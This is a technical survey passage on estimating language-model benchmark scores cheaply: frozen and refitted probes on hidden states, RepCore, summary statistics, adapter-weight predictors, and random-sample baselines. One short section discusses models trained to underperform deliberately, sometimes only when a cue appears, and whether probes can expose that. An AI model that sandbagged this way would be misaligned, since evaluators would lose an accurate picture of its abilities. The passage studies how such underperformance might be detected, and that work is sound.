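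Some of the loss in practice may come from new questions rather than the new model. Jafar, Ghani and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?*, kept Gemma-3-4B-IT unchanged and tested answer-error probes on unfamiliar question sets. The average AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.56 on medical questions and from 0.76 to 0.71 on reading comprehension. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, the effect of new questions varied by model. A Llama probe kept 81% of its advantage over always guessing the more common outcome, while Gemma and Qwen probes did worse than that guess on average. A developer who changes the questions and the model together can't tell which change caused an error.

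### Rotated directions

Frozen probes sometimes transfer better than Duan's results suggest. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models to separate safe from unsafe requests, using the 450 prompts in the XSTest benchmark. He then applied each probe unchanged to the developer's instruction-tuned version of the same base model and to a distilled version that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning written by its stronger R1 model.

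In each model, the direction was measured from the average internal state on safe prompts to the average on unsafe prompts. The angle between the base model's direction and a derived model's shows how far training rotated it.

| Base model | AUROC on base | Distilled: rotation | Change in AUROC | Instruction-tuned: rotation | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 34.9° | −0.003 | 33.6° | −0.006 |
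| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 35.1° | −0.011 | 24.2° | +0.017 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 31.2° | +0.003 | 17.4° | +0.027 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 30.5° | +0.010 | 17.1° | +0.006 |

On a second set of prompts, which the probes had not been trained on, changes in AUROC ranged from −0.015 to +0.053. The size of the rotation did not predict the change.

Geometry explains why a rotation of 30° does so little damage. Suppose the safe and unsafe prompts form two round clouds of equal spread. Their separation is the distance between their centers divided by the spread, and for normally distributed scores

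AUROC = Φ(separation / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A probe whose direction is off by an angle θ keeps a share cos θ of the separation. At 30° this is 87%, which would lower an AUROC of 0.93 only to about 0.90. In the distilled models, the frozen probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation that refitted probes achieved, somewhat more than the angles implied. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation was perpendicular to the probe's weights, where it has no effect.

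The label in this experiment is the harmfulness of the request, which doesn't depend on the model, whereas whether a model answers a question correctly can change with every version. The results therefore show that coordinates can remain compatible after heavy fine-tuning, but they don't show that a probe for accuracy would transfer.

They also include a case where the ranking stayed stable but the average shifted. The second prompt set contains 1,319 requests that sound harmful but are benign. At the default threshold, the probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of them in the base models and 38% to 68% in the distilled models, although AUROC on this set barely changed. The prompts and labels were the same, so a real change in harmfulness can't explain the increase. If a probe for success shifted in this way, the predicted benchmark score would rise or fall without a real change in performance.

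### Gains that the prompt may not show

In a preliminary run, Tsatsos also tested models trained from the same kinds of base model using only reinforcement learning. Their hidden states were almost identical to those of the base models. For the same prompt, the two models' states had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 (1 means the same direction), and the states had moved by only 0.6% to 1.8% of their length. The AUROC of the frozen safety probe changed by at most 0.002. Tsatsos left these models out of his main study because they differed too little from their base models to test whether a probe still works after a model changes.

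Such small movements would be a problem for a success probe if the training had raised accuracy, because a frozen probe could predict a large gain only if the movement happened to point along w. If hidden states had length 100 and 4,096 components, and the probe's prediction rose by 10 points for each unit of movement along w, a movement of 1.8 units along w would raise the prediction by 18 points. A movement of the same size in a random direction would typically change it by only 0.3 points.

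Fine-tuning can raise a model's score substantially while barely changing its internal states at the end of the prompt. Suppose a solution has 100 steps and fails if any one of them is wrong. If the chance of error per step falls from 1% to 0.5%, the model's success rate rises from 37% to 61%. Training that made each step slightly more reliable could therefore add 24 points to the score, even if the model processed the question in almost the same way as before.

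A study of written arithmetic also suggests that some of the relevant information appears only as the model writes its answer. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) fitted probes on two checkpoints from different stages of post-training. At the last prompt token, the probes could identify the carries in a calculation fairly well, but not reliably the digit the model would write. Predicting success doesn't require knowing the answer in advance, but the probe results were similar for both checkpoints, so these hidden states would give a frozen probe little basis for telling the checkpoints apart.

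Reinforcement learning does not always keep the similarity as high as 0.9998. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) compared Qwen3-0.6B with a public version trained by reinforcement learning on GSM8K. The average similarity between their final-layer states for the same prompt was 0.49. The direction that separated reasoning questions from factual ones rotated by about 63° (a cosine of about 0.45). A probe refitted on the new model still separated the two types perfectly, but the task was easy, since a classifier using only the words reached an AUROC of 0.99.

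Tsatsos used short prompts about safety, while Nabi used mathematics and trivia questions and a much smaller model, so their results could differ because of the prompts, the models or the training. A developer can measure how far fine-tuning has moved the hidden states on the actual benchmark questions with one reading pass through each model. If they have hardly moved, a frozen probe will probably predict nearly the same score as it did for the base model. If they have moved a lot, its predictions may change for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

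### Movement caused by adapters

Prasanth K (2026), in *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, measured the movement d directly by subtracting the hidden states of Gemma-2-9B from those of versions with adapters. The adapters were trained on 10,000 general instructions and differed in rank, which sets how many numbers training can adjust. The average length of d grew from about 20 at layer 5 to about 330 at layer 38 of 42. Rank made little difference, although the largest adapter had eight times as many trainable numbers as the smallest. Hidden states usually get longer in later layers, so the growth doesn't show that a probe on an early layer would transfer better, and Duan found losses at most of the depths he tested.

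For a probe, the direction of the movement matters more than its length. Prasanth K used sparse autoencoders, which break hidden states down into a large set of recurring directions, to compare the directions in d with those in the base model. The cosine between each adapter direction and its closest match averaged only 0.07. Prasanth K treats this as slightly above chance, assuming that random directions would give a value near zero. But each match is the best of 16,384 candidates in a space of 3,584 dimensions, and the best match among that many random directions would also have a cosine of about 0.07.

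If fine-tuning moves the internal states mostly in directions unrelated to those the base model uses, much of that movement will be perpendicular to w and won't affect a frozen probe's output. This helps preserve the probe's ranking of questions, but the probe could also miss an improvement the adapter caused.

### Changes in the form of the answer

Fine-tuning often changes how a model writes, and hidden states at the end of the prompt partly reflect the model's writing habits. *Emergent Response Planning in LLM* (2025) found that simple probes on these states can predict features of the coming response, such as how confident the answer will be. Ashok and May found that their probes were less confident for prompts that led to longer outputs.

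A success probe may learn a link between answer length and failure that holds only in the base model. For example, if the base model tends to write long answers to questions it can't solve, the probe may treat signs of a long answer as signs of failure. Fine-tuning the model to reason at length on every question could then lower the predicted score while the actual score rises.

Grading rules can have the opposite effect. Suppose a base model solves 60% of the problems but puts a sixth of its correct answers in a form the grading program can't recognize, so it scores 50%. A little training on the required form raises the score to 60% without any improvement in mathematics. A frozen probe fitted on the old grades predicts 50% for the base model, and its prediction will rise for the trained version only if the change in answer format moves the hidden states along w. An evaluator can find such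 problems by reading a few dozen answers from each version and counting how many are cut off or in the wrong form.

### Models trained to underperform

A model can also score badly because someone trained it to answer worse than it could, either on all questions or only when the prompt contains a certain cue. Ravulapalli and Chadha cite Mallen and colleagues (2023), who recovered correct answers from the middle layers of models fine-tuned to answer incorrectly. If the hidden states of such a model still resemble those that accompanied correct answers before the training, a frozen probe will predict something close to the old score. That prediction will be too high for the benchmark, though it may be a better guide to what the model is capable of.

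A predicted score far above the measured one is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove deliberate underperformance. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, random damage to the weights alone made the probe predict a score 16 points too high, and answers in the wrong form can produce the same gap. Refitting the probe doesn't show whether the underperformance is deliberate, because a refitted probe learns to predict the low scores. If the poor performance depends on a cue, refitting also requires examples that contain the cue.

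### Repairing a frozen probe

Duan's least demanding repair requires no new labels. He ran the same prompts through both models, fitted a map from the updated model's hidden states to the base model's, and applied the frozen probe to the mapped states. In 111 of the 216 cases he tested, the probe had lost enough AUROC to need repair. In all 111, the map either recovered at least half of the loss or brought the AUROC above 0.70.

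For predicting a benchmark score, this repair can remove the very change the evaluator wants to measure. A least-squares map with a constant term makes the average mapped state equal to the base model's average state on the prompts used to fit it. If those are the benchmark's own questions, a linear probe's average prediction becomes

w · h̄ + b

where h̄ is the base model's average. Every fine-tuned version then gets the base model's predicted score. The repair works for harmfulness because the labels don't change between versions. It could also help to rank questions by difficulty, but it can't show which version is better. Standardizing each version's hidden states by that version's own averages causes the same problem.

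A probe with fewer weights might be less sensitive to the changes that fine-tuning makes to a model's hidden states, and so need less adjustment. Jafar and colleagues trained probes on several question sets and tested them on another. On medical questions, using only 250 of the 2,560 components of the hidden state raised the AUROC from 0.63 to 0.69. A random choice of 250 components reached 0.68, so most of the gain came from having fewer weights to fit. This is only indirect evidence about fine-tuning, because they changed the questions and not the model.

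Refitting the predictor on the new version corrects both the ranking and the average, but it requires new graded answers. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) found that about fifty labeled examples were enough to estimate a direction separating right from wrong answers. But those probes read the answer as well as the question, and their AUROC was only 0.69. A probe that reads only the question may need many more examples. If an evaluator graded 2,500 answers, those grades alone would give the version's average score on such questions with a standard error of at most one point, so refitting would be worthwhile only if the probe were then reused.

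## Studies across many models

A predictor fitted on many models at once might work on a new version of a model without refitting, which requires graded answers. Each model counts as one data point, with its benchmark score as the outcome, so the training data show how scores differ between models. The disadvantage is that every data point requires a complete benchmark run.

### Making models comparable

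A linear probe with 4,096 weights doesn't work on a hidden state with 2,048 components. Even if two models have hidden states of the same size, the seventeenth component of one has no particular relation to the seventeenth component of the other, because the models started training from different random weights. The models may also have different numbers of layers and split text into tokens differently.

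One remedy is alignment, in which researchers fit a separate linear map from each model into a shared space. If they fit the maps to predict correct answers, they need graded answers from every model, including any new one.

Summary statistics avoid this by reducing a model's hidden states to a few numbers that don't depend on the coordinates, such as the number of directions in which the states vary. But two models can have the same statistics and still differ in the information that matters for a benchmark.

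Distances between inputs keep more detail. A researcher can measure how far apart a model's hidden states are for each pair of questions, which gives 499,500 distances for 1,000 questions. Every model has the same number of distances, whatever the size of its hidden states, and rotating the states doesn't change the distances.

An early study, *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing* (Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz, 2022), instead compared models by the accuracy of probes that tested for specific abilities. Probe accuracy is on the same 0-to-1 scale for every model, and the correct labels come with the test data, so the model doesn't have to generate answers. Accuracies on only three such tests predicted performance after fine-tuning with errors 40% to 80% smaller than those of the baselines. At that time, researchers usually judged a language model by its performance after fine-tuning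 on a task, and they used probes mainly to study what models represent.

### RepCore: fewer questions for the new model

In *Learning More from Less*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) used alignment to decide which questions a new model should answer. Their method, RepCore, has five steps.

1. Ten "source" models answer the whole benchmark, and a program grades the answers. The researchers record each model's final-layer hidden state at the last token of its answer.
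2. A separate linear map for each source model turns its hidden states into 4,096 numbers, and a network shared by all ten models reduces these to 32. Training adjusts the maps and the network so that a linear classifier can tell from the 32 numbers whether the answer was right.
3. For each question, they average the 32 numbers over the ten models. They then sort the questions into K groups that point in similar directions, and pick the question nearest the center of each group.
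4. The new model answers only these K questions.
5. A regression estimates its results on the rest.

The regression uses the share xᵢ of source models that got question i right. From the new model's K graded answers, it fits a line

ŷᵢ = a + b xᵢ

and the estimated score over all m questions is

Ŝ = (graded answers to the K questions + Σ ŷᵢ over the other questions) / m

where each graded answer counts 1 or 0. Only a and b are specific to the new model, and its hidden states play no part in the calculation. The source models' hidden states come from the end of a written answer, so RepCore isn't input-only prediction at any stage. It reduces decoding without removing it. On MMLU-Pro, for example, the new model answers between 10 and 50 questions instead of 12,032.

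Zhang and colleagues tested RepCore with more than 200 models on five benchmarks: ARC Challenge (school science questions), BBH, GSM8K, MMLU-Pro and SEED-Bench-2-Plus (questions about images that contain text). Each benchmark had results from 90 to 101 models. The researchers drew ten source models at random, held out the rest, and repeated this ten times. The table shows averages over the five benchmarks and includes random selection of questions for comparison.

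| Questions answered | Rank correlation, RepCore | Rank correlation, random | Mean error in points, RepCore | Mean error in points, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.712 | 0.672 | 8.3 | 10.9 |
| 20 | 0.820 | 0.790 | 5.9 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 0.868 | 0.849 | 4.9 | 6.2 |
| 50 | 0.914 | 0.901 | 3.8 | 4.7 |
| 100 | 0.954 | 0.947 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| 200 | 0.975 | 0.972 | 2.1 | 2.3 |

RepCore's advantage over random choice is largest with very few questions and almost disappears at 200. Only part of this advantage comes from the hidden states, because RepCore also uses the regression, while the random baseline takes the share of correct answers in the sample. In a fairer comparison, the researchers kept the regression but grouped the questions by which source models had answered them correctly. With 30 questions, this method had a mean error of 5.5 points, compared with 4.9 for RepCore and 6.2 for random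 choice. The hidden states therefore account for 0.6 points of RepCore's 1.3-point improvement over random choice.

Difficulty explains some of what the 32 numbers measure. On BBH, the direction in which they varied most accounted for half of their variance and had a correlation of about 0.46 with the share of models that solved a question. The numbers also separated different kinds of task among questions of similar difficulty.

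Evaluating the source models took an average of 2.7 hours per model on each benchmark, or about 27 hours per benchmark for ten models run one after another. Recording the hidden states added 0.4% to this time. A developer can reuse the chosen questions for every later model, so this initial time matters less as the number of models grows.

### RepCore and closely related models

The random splits could put models from the same family in both the source and held-out sets. Zhang and colleagues also ran a stricter test, with source models drawn from the 30 oldest and only newer models held out. With 30 questions, the mean error was 5.0 points, hardly different from the random splits. The rank correlation was 0.853, only slightly above the 0.845 for random questions.

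The rank correlation fell from 0.868 with a mixed pool of source models to 0.848 with only Qwen and Ovis models and 0.686 with only Llama and InternVL models. A company that has graded only versions of its own model would have an even narrower pool, but it would also be predicting scores for a narrower range of models.

Closely related models are hard to tell apart with so few questions. Suppose version A is right and version B wrong on 6% of the questions, and the reverse is true on 4%, so A is two points better. On 50 randomly chosen questions, the measured difference has a standard error of about 4.5 points, more than twice the true gap. RepCore's questions may do somewhat better than random ones, but its advantage in the table is small, so there is little reason to expect a large improvement.

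If two fine-tuned versions of a model disagree on only 2% of the questions, a random sample of 50 questions has a 36% chance of including none of the ones they disagree on. If RepCore's chosen questions include none of them, it gives both versions the same score, because its estimate depends only on a new model's answers to the chosen questions. RepCore is therefore better suited to placing an unfamiliar model on a leaderboard than to choosing between two fine-tuned versions.

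### Latent Performance Profiling

Summary statistics require no answers from the new model. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) calculated three of them for eight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters: five Qwen models, two Llama models and one Mistral model. The models read 100 general instructions, not benchmark questions.

The first statistic is the entropy of the next-token prediction, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. The researchers averaged the entropy over the prompts at each text length and called the lowest average the uncertainty floor.

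The other two describe how hidden states in the last layer vary. If λ₁ to λ_K are the variances along K perpendicular directions, and pᵢ is each direction's share of the total, then

participation ratio = (Σλᵢ)² / (K × Σλᵢ²)

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ) / K

The participation ratio and the effective rank both equal 1 if the hidden states vary equally in all K directions, and 1/K if they vary in only one. For example, if the variances in four directions are 3, 1, 0 and 0, the participation ratio is 0.40 and the effective rank is 0.44. Rotating the hidden states doesn't change either value.

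Models with similar scores often had different profiles. Llama-3B and Llama-8B were 0.2 points apart on IFEval, a test of following instructions, but Llama-3B had a higher uncertainty floor and its hidden states varied in more directions. Qwen-3B and Mistral-7B scored about the same on BBH, but Qwen-3B's hidden states were much more concentrated. Chakraborty and colleagues present these differences as information that benchmarks miss. They are a problem for predicting scores, because models with very different profiles can score almost the same.

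All nine correlations between the three statistics and the scores on MMLU-Pro, BBH and IFEval were negative, from −0.32 to about −0.75. Only one was statistically significant, even before correcting for the number of tests. Eight models are too few to measure such correlations precisely. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of −0.70 runs from −0.94 to 0.01.

Model size may explain much of the relationship. The uncertainty floor correlated at −0.85 with the logarithm of the parameter count, which a developer knows without running the model. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, the rank correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.80, but it shrank to −0.29 after the researchers controlled for size. Fine-tuned versions of one base model normally have the same size, so any part of the correlation that comes from size would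 not help a developer choose between them.

The profiles matched performance more closely on two tasks that Chakraborty and colleagues designed with the statistics in mind. Models with a lower uncertainty floor tended to resolve ambiguous sentences more accurately (correlation −0.79), and those with more concentrated hidden states tended to complete symbol patterns better. The first correlation ranged from −0.44 to −0.87 depending on the lengths of text used to measure entropy. The researchers held out no models and did not fit a predictor of scores. They recommend reporting the profiles alongside benchmark results, not in place of them.

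### Compression and preference in 47 models

*Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, gives stronger evidence that a summary of hidden states can be related to scores. It examined 47 open-weight models from six families and measured how much information their hidden states contain about the current token ("complexity") and the next one ("expressivity").

To estimate this, they scale every hidden state to the same length and compare it with a fixed set of random directions. The entropy of the average match shows how widely the states spread. They then repeat the calculation separately for each token:

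information about the token = overall spread − average spread when the token is known

The ratio of expressivity to complexity measures compression. A high ratio means the hidden states contain little information about the current token beyond what helps predict the next one.

The researchers ran the 47 models on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text. The rank correlation with the average score on six benchmarks was −0.38 for complexity, 0.08 for expressivity and 0.52 for their ratio. The researchers also took 10,000 samples from a dataset in which people had marked one of two responses as preferred, and measured how much information the hidden states contain about whether a response was the preferred one. This "preference information" had a higher rank correlation with the average score, 0.76.

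If both quantities were normally distributed, a rank correlation of 0.76 would put about 78% of model pairs in the right order and 0.52 would put about 68%, compared with 50% for guessing. The published correlations cover all 47 models, with none held out, so they don't show how many points off the predicted score for a new model would be.

Because the models are not given the benchmark questions, each measure has a single value per model. One measure alone therefore can't show that a model is strong in mathematics and weak in factual knowledge. The compression ratio was related to scores in mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge, but not in instruction following. Preference information did predict instruction-following scores.

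Post-training can increase preference information while hardly changing complexity, so complexity would be of little use for distinguishing fine-tuned versions of one base model. Preference information could distinguish them, but it might rise simply because a version had more training on human preferences, even if that version got no better at mathematics. Conklin and colleagues suggest using their measures to choose between checkpoints, but leave testing this to future work.

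### Twenty-five versions of BERT

A comparison is more controlled when the models differ only in their random starting weights, because size, architecture and training data can't explain differences between them. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) describes 25 versions of BERT trained this way and reports results from fine-tuning each version five times on a set of language tasks. Summary statistics of these models' internal states can be compared even though the coordinates differ.

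The doctoral thesis *Information Structure in Mappings* (Conklin, 2025) measured the hidden states of all 25 models before fine-tuning, using 10 million sentences of web text, and compared the results with the models' later scores on SST-2 and QNLI. In SST-2, a model classifies a sentence as positive or negative, which it can often do from single words. QNLI requires it to relate the meanings of two sentences.

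The results fit this difference. Models whose hidden states contained more information about sequences of two or three tokens did better on QNLI, with a rank correlation of 0.410. For information about single tokens, the correlation was 0.247 with SST-2 and −0.138 with QNLI. Nine of the 14 correlations reported for the two tasks were not statistically significant.

Even the significant results are less certain than their p-values suggest, because the p-values treat the 125 fine-tuned models as independent when there are only 25 different pretrained models to measure. A correlation of 0.41 also accounts for only about 17% of the variation in rank, and the analysis held out no models.

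The method can't distinguish fine-tuned versions of the same pretrained model. Conklin took the measurements before fine-tuning, so the five versions of each model have the same values and would get the same prediction. Such a measure could at most help a developer decide which pretrained model to fine-tune.

### Predicting accuracy from adapter weights

Adapters trained on the same base model are easier to compare because their weights change the same matrices. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) predicted the accuracy of such adapters from their weights alone, without using any questions or running the language model.

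An adapter changes a model's weights by adding BA, the product of two thin matrices, and many different pairs of B and A have the same product. For example, doubling every number in B and halving every number in A changes the stored file but not the model's behavior. A predictor that takes B and A directly as input might therefore treat two adapters with the same effect as different.

W2T solves this by rewriting the product as a sum,

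BA = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

where each u and v is a direction of length 1 and σ gives the strength of that component. This is the singular value decomposition, which is the same for every pair with the same product, apart from details such as signs that the method fixes by convention. A small transformer takes in the components from all the adapted matrices and predicts the adapter's accuracy.

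The researchers trained 10,000 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. They used 80% of these for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. The table compares three methods on the test adapters: W2T, a simple neural network that reads B and A directly, and GLNet, an earlier method that also handles equivalent pairs.

| Predictor | Mean error (points) | Typical error (points) | Pearson's r | Rank correlation |
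|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network | 1.29 | 3.31 | 0.719 | 0.716 |
| GLNet | 0.43 | 1.90 | 0.928 | 0.942 |
| W2T | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.990 | 0.954 |

These errors are small enough to distinguish many closely related models. Given W2T's typical error and correlation, the standard deviation of the adapters' scores was at most about 4.7 points, so the high correlation doesn't come from mixing very weak and very strong models. If the standard deviation were 1.5 points, the same typical error would still give an R² of 0.80.

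But the adapters are unusually similar. They all have the same base model, training data, rank and set of adapted matrices. They differ in settings such as the learning rate (the size of each training step), the number of passes through the data, and dropout (the share of values that training randomly sets to zero). W2T may mainly have learned to recognize how long and how strongly an adapter was trained. Han and colleagues did not compare it with a predictor that uses only these settings, which a developer would normally have recorded.

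A company that fine-tunes a model for twenty customers has a different problem, because each version learns from different data. Luo and colleagues' experiments with data properties and early training measurements are closer to this case, but their predictions were less accurate. Han and colleagues did not test whether their accuracy predictor works on adapters trained for another task or another language model.

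They did use the trained network to search a mixed collection of adapters for those trained on the same task as a given example. On three of four tasks, this worked better than comparing raw weights, but it worked worse on the fourth, GSM8K. The experiment shows that the network had learned something about the tasks adapters were trained on, but not that it could predict how well they would do on a new benchmark.

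W2T also would not save time for a small collection of adapters. Its training set contained about 8,000 adapters, each with a measured accuracy. Predicting twenty new scores would not justify building a training set that large, though a platform that hosts many similar adapters might already have enough to train on.

### Audits where generating the output is illegal

For most benchmarks, an evaluator can check a prediction by having the model answer the questions. An evaluator can't legally do this for models specialized to produce child sexual abuse material in the United States and some other jurisdictions, where attempting to generate such material is illegal even for a safety test. A platform that hosts adapters therefore can't test a suspicious upload by looking at its outputs. Reviewing outputs for other harmful content can also cause reviewers psychological harm.

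In *Evaluation without Generation*, Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026) studied whether a platform could identify these adapters from a model's internal state. They tested image models, not language models. They ran an adapted model on random noise, recorded its activations without producing an image, and used a classifier to compare them with those of known adapters. The classifier's label shows what kind of material an adapter was trained on, not how well the adapter performs.

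The researchers accessed 18, 34 and 74 target adapters for three base models through authorized organizations, without handling the underlying material. They compared these with about 1,000 public adapters and tested the classifier with five-fold cross-validation. The classifier identified every target adapter. It wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary adapters for two of the base models and 4.2% for the third.

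A perfect result on so few examples leaves considerable uncertainty. All 18 adapters in the smallest group were detected, but even if they were an independent random sample, the true detection rate could be as low as 85% at 95% confidence. Suriyakumar and colleagues therefore present the result as evidence that the groups are separable in their data, not as an estimate of accuracy in everyday use.

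Cross-validation also can't rule out that a classifier recognizes how an adapter was made or which dataset it was trained on. The researchers examined this in a separate experiment with about 1,000 adapters trained on ordinary images and 1,000 trained on adult pornography. The classifier still separated the two kinds of content well when they held out whole datasets. For two of the three base models, it did little better than chance at distinguishing datasets with the same kind of content, which suggests that it had mostly learned to detect the content.

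The method separates closely related models, in that all the adapters in each comparison modify the same type of base model. But the classifier only has to tell different specializations apart, which is easier than ranking two versions trained for the same purpose. That may be enough for an audit to decide which uploads need further investigation. One platform reports hundreds of thousands of new adapters in one month, and even a 1% false alarm rate would wrongly flag about 1,000 of every 100,000 harmless uploads.

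## Comparison with other cheap ways to estimate a score

If generating the output is legal, an evaluator can always generate answers to a random sample of the questions. This needs no hidden states, training data or results from other models, and its error is easy to calculate. A probe is worth building only if it gives a better estimate with the same resources. Other alternatives to a probe use existing results from other models or benchmarks, or have the model read a worked solution or answer questions about its own answer.

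### A random sample at equal cost

The six benchmarks that Liu and colleagues used for OLMo 3 base checkpoints have about 17,500 test questions in total, and their probe scored a checkpoint 15.6 times as fast as an ordinary run. If every question takes equally long to answer, the time for one probe evaluation is enough to decode 17,500/15.6, or about 1,120, answers. For m questions, a score S and a speed-up of f, a sample that takes as long as the probe has a standard error of

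SE = √(S(1 − S) × f / m)

The table gives this error for a score of 50%, using the speed-ups for all three versions of the model.

| | Base | Instruct | Think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up of the probe | 15.6× | 61.4× | 231.8× |
| Answers decoded in the same time | 1,120 | 285 | 76 |
| Standard error of the sample | 1.5 points | 3.0 points | 5.7 points |

A probe's advantage over a sample of generated answers grows as answers get longer, because the reading pass takes the same time however much the model would write afterwards. The same amount of compute produces fewer long answers, and the sample's error grows with the square root of the probe's speed-up. The probe's error does not necessarily grow, since the probes for Think ranked questions about as well as those for Instruct.

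The formula also gives the speed-up at which a probe and a sample are equally accurate. On the undamaged base checkpoint, the probe's pooled score was 1.8 points too high, which is the typical error of a sample at a speed-up of about 23. The probe was only 15.6 times as fast, and a sample at that speed-up would have been slightly more accurate. On the two checkpoints damaged with noise, the probe was off by 4.5 and 16.3 points, so the break-even speed-ups are about 140 and 2,300.

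For a random sample, the assumption that each question takes the same amount of compute only has to hold on average. But small batches use a GPU less efficiently, and a run of 76 answers can't finish until the longest one does, so a sample of long answers may take more time than calculated.

The pooled score also hides large differences between benchmarks, because 80% of the questions come from MMLU. A proportional sample of 1,120 questions would include only 32 from MATH and four from HumanEval, so their scores would have standard errors of up to 9 and 25 points, respectively. An evaluator who wants a score for each benchmark could instead generate answers to all 64 HumanEval problems and about 210 questions from each of the other benchmarks, which keeps every standard error below about 3.5 points.

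### Counting the preparation time

Liu and colleagues compared the probe with random samples of 2% of each benchmark. On MMLU, the probe was off by 1.6 points and the sample by 3.2. The sample's error is close to what theory predicts, because 2% of MMLU is 280 questions, which gives a standard error of about 3.0 points. On HumanEval, 2% is a single problem, so almost any method would be more accurate than the sample.

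The comparison was meant to give both methods the same amount of time, but the samples were much too small. Liu and colleagues assumed that preparing the probe takes at least as long as one full benchmark run and spread that time over 50 evaluations, which gave a 2% sample. By their timings, preparing the base model's probe took as long as about 11 full runs, or 22% of a run per evaluation. The reading pass adds another 6%, for a total of 28%. The 2% sample takes only about a third as long as the reading pass alone.

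With the correct time limit, the result on MMLU changes. A sample that takes as long as the reading pass contains about 900 MMLU questions and has an average error of about 1.3 points, slightly less than the probe's 1.6. Including the preparation time in the limit increases the sample to about 3,900 questions and reduces its average error to about 0.6 points.

Preparation also weakens the case for probes on long answers. If preparing the probe takes as long as K full runs and the developer uses it N times, an equally expensive sample contains a share

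1/f + K/N

of the questions. For Think, K is about 9. With 50 evaluations, the sample has about 3,200 questions and a standard error of 0.9 points, and with 500 evaluations it has about 390 questions and a standard error of 2.5 points. The figure of 5.7 points applies only if the developer uses the probe so often that its preparation time no longer matters.

### Results from other models

A sample of questions is more informative if many other models have already answered the whole benchmark. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* tested this idea on 19 benchmarks, with at least 84 models on each. The simplest of its successful methods draws 50 random questions and uses the other models' results to fit a regression that predicts a model's full score from its results on those 50. It then applies the regression to the new model.

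Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) reported in *tinyBenchmarks* that 100 curated questions are enough to estimate a model's MMLU score accurately. Their method uses item response theory, a technique from educational testing that assigns each model an ability level and each question a difficulty level, then calculates the chance of a correct answer from the two.

The first test used known and new models drawn at random from the same pool. The second, harder test used the weaker half of the models as the known ones and the top 30% as the new ones. The table gives the average error in points. The method in the last row corrects its predictions with the graded sample.

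| Method | Similar models, 50 questions | Similar models, 200 questions | Stronger models, 50 questions | Stronger models, 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 4.8 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Sample with regression | 2.9 | 1.5 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Item response theory | 3.3 | 1.4 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Corrected predictions | 3.3 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

Regression cut the error by more than a third for models like those it was fitted on, but nearly tripled it for stronger ones. Using more questions barely reduced the error for the stronger models, so most of that error is bias, not noise. The regression was fitted only on weaker models, which probably pulled its predictions toward their scores.

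For similar models, the best method had an average error of 2.7 points with 50 questions, while a random sample of 100 questions had an average error of 3.3. The method tries 10,000 random sets of questions and keeps the most predictive one. Its result contradicts the study's conclusion that no method beats a random sample twice as large.

Fine-tuned versions usually resemble their base model, so a company with results from many earlier versions is closer to the favorable case. But an error of nearly three points is larger than many of the score differences between such versions. RepCore, which uses hidden states to choose the questions, has the same limitation.

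### Comparing answers with stored ones

*Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses* (Helm, Johnson and Priebe, 2026) uses the text of the answers instead of their grades. A separate model turns each answer into a vector, and the method measures the distance between each pair of models' answers to the same questions. It then places the models on a low-dimensional map that preserves these distances as well as possible, and predicts the new model's score from the known scores of nearby models. The new model's answers don't need to be graded, which helps when grading is expensive.

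They tested it on four tasks, leaving out all models from the new model's family. The table gives average errors in points. The first column shows the error from always predicting the average score of the other models.

| Task | Average of other models | Sample of 16 | Stored answers, 16 | Sample of 64 | Stored answers, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench (legal reasoning) | 9.3 | 9.6 | 5.1 | 4.8 | 3.4 |
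| MedQA (medical exams) | 13.1 | 8.7 | 6.6 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| WMT-14 (translation) | 4.9 | 3.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| MATH | 23.4 | 7.9 | 8.2 | 3.9 | 7.0 |

The method's advantage over a plain sample is largest with very few answers. With a single LegalBench answer, the method was off by 9.0 points and the plain sample by 46.2. However, predicting the average of the other models would have been almost as accurate as using the stored answers. On MATH, the method was worse than a plain sample with 16 or more questions. Helm and colleagues reduced the MATH error at 64 questions to 4.2 points by combining their method with item response theory, which does use the grades.

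The method requires every model to have answered the same questions. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) removes this requirement, so an evaluator can also use data in which different models answered different questions.

### Scores from other benchmarks

An evaluator can sometimes estimate a score without running the model at all. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which filled 23.3% of the possible combinations. Their method, BenchPress, fills in the rest. It first stretches the score scale near 0 and 100% with the logit function, log(s/(1 − s)), and then approximates each transformed score as

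u₁v₁ + u₂v₂

where the two numbers u belong to the model and the two numbers v belong to the benchmark. The fit alternates between the two sets, holding one fixed while it adjusts the other. Two numbers per model are enough because models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on many others.

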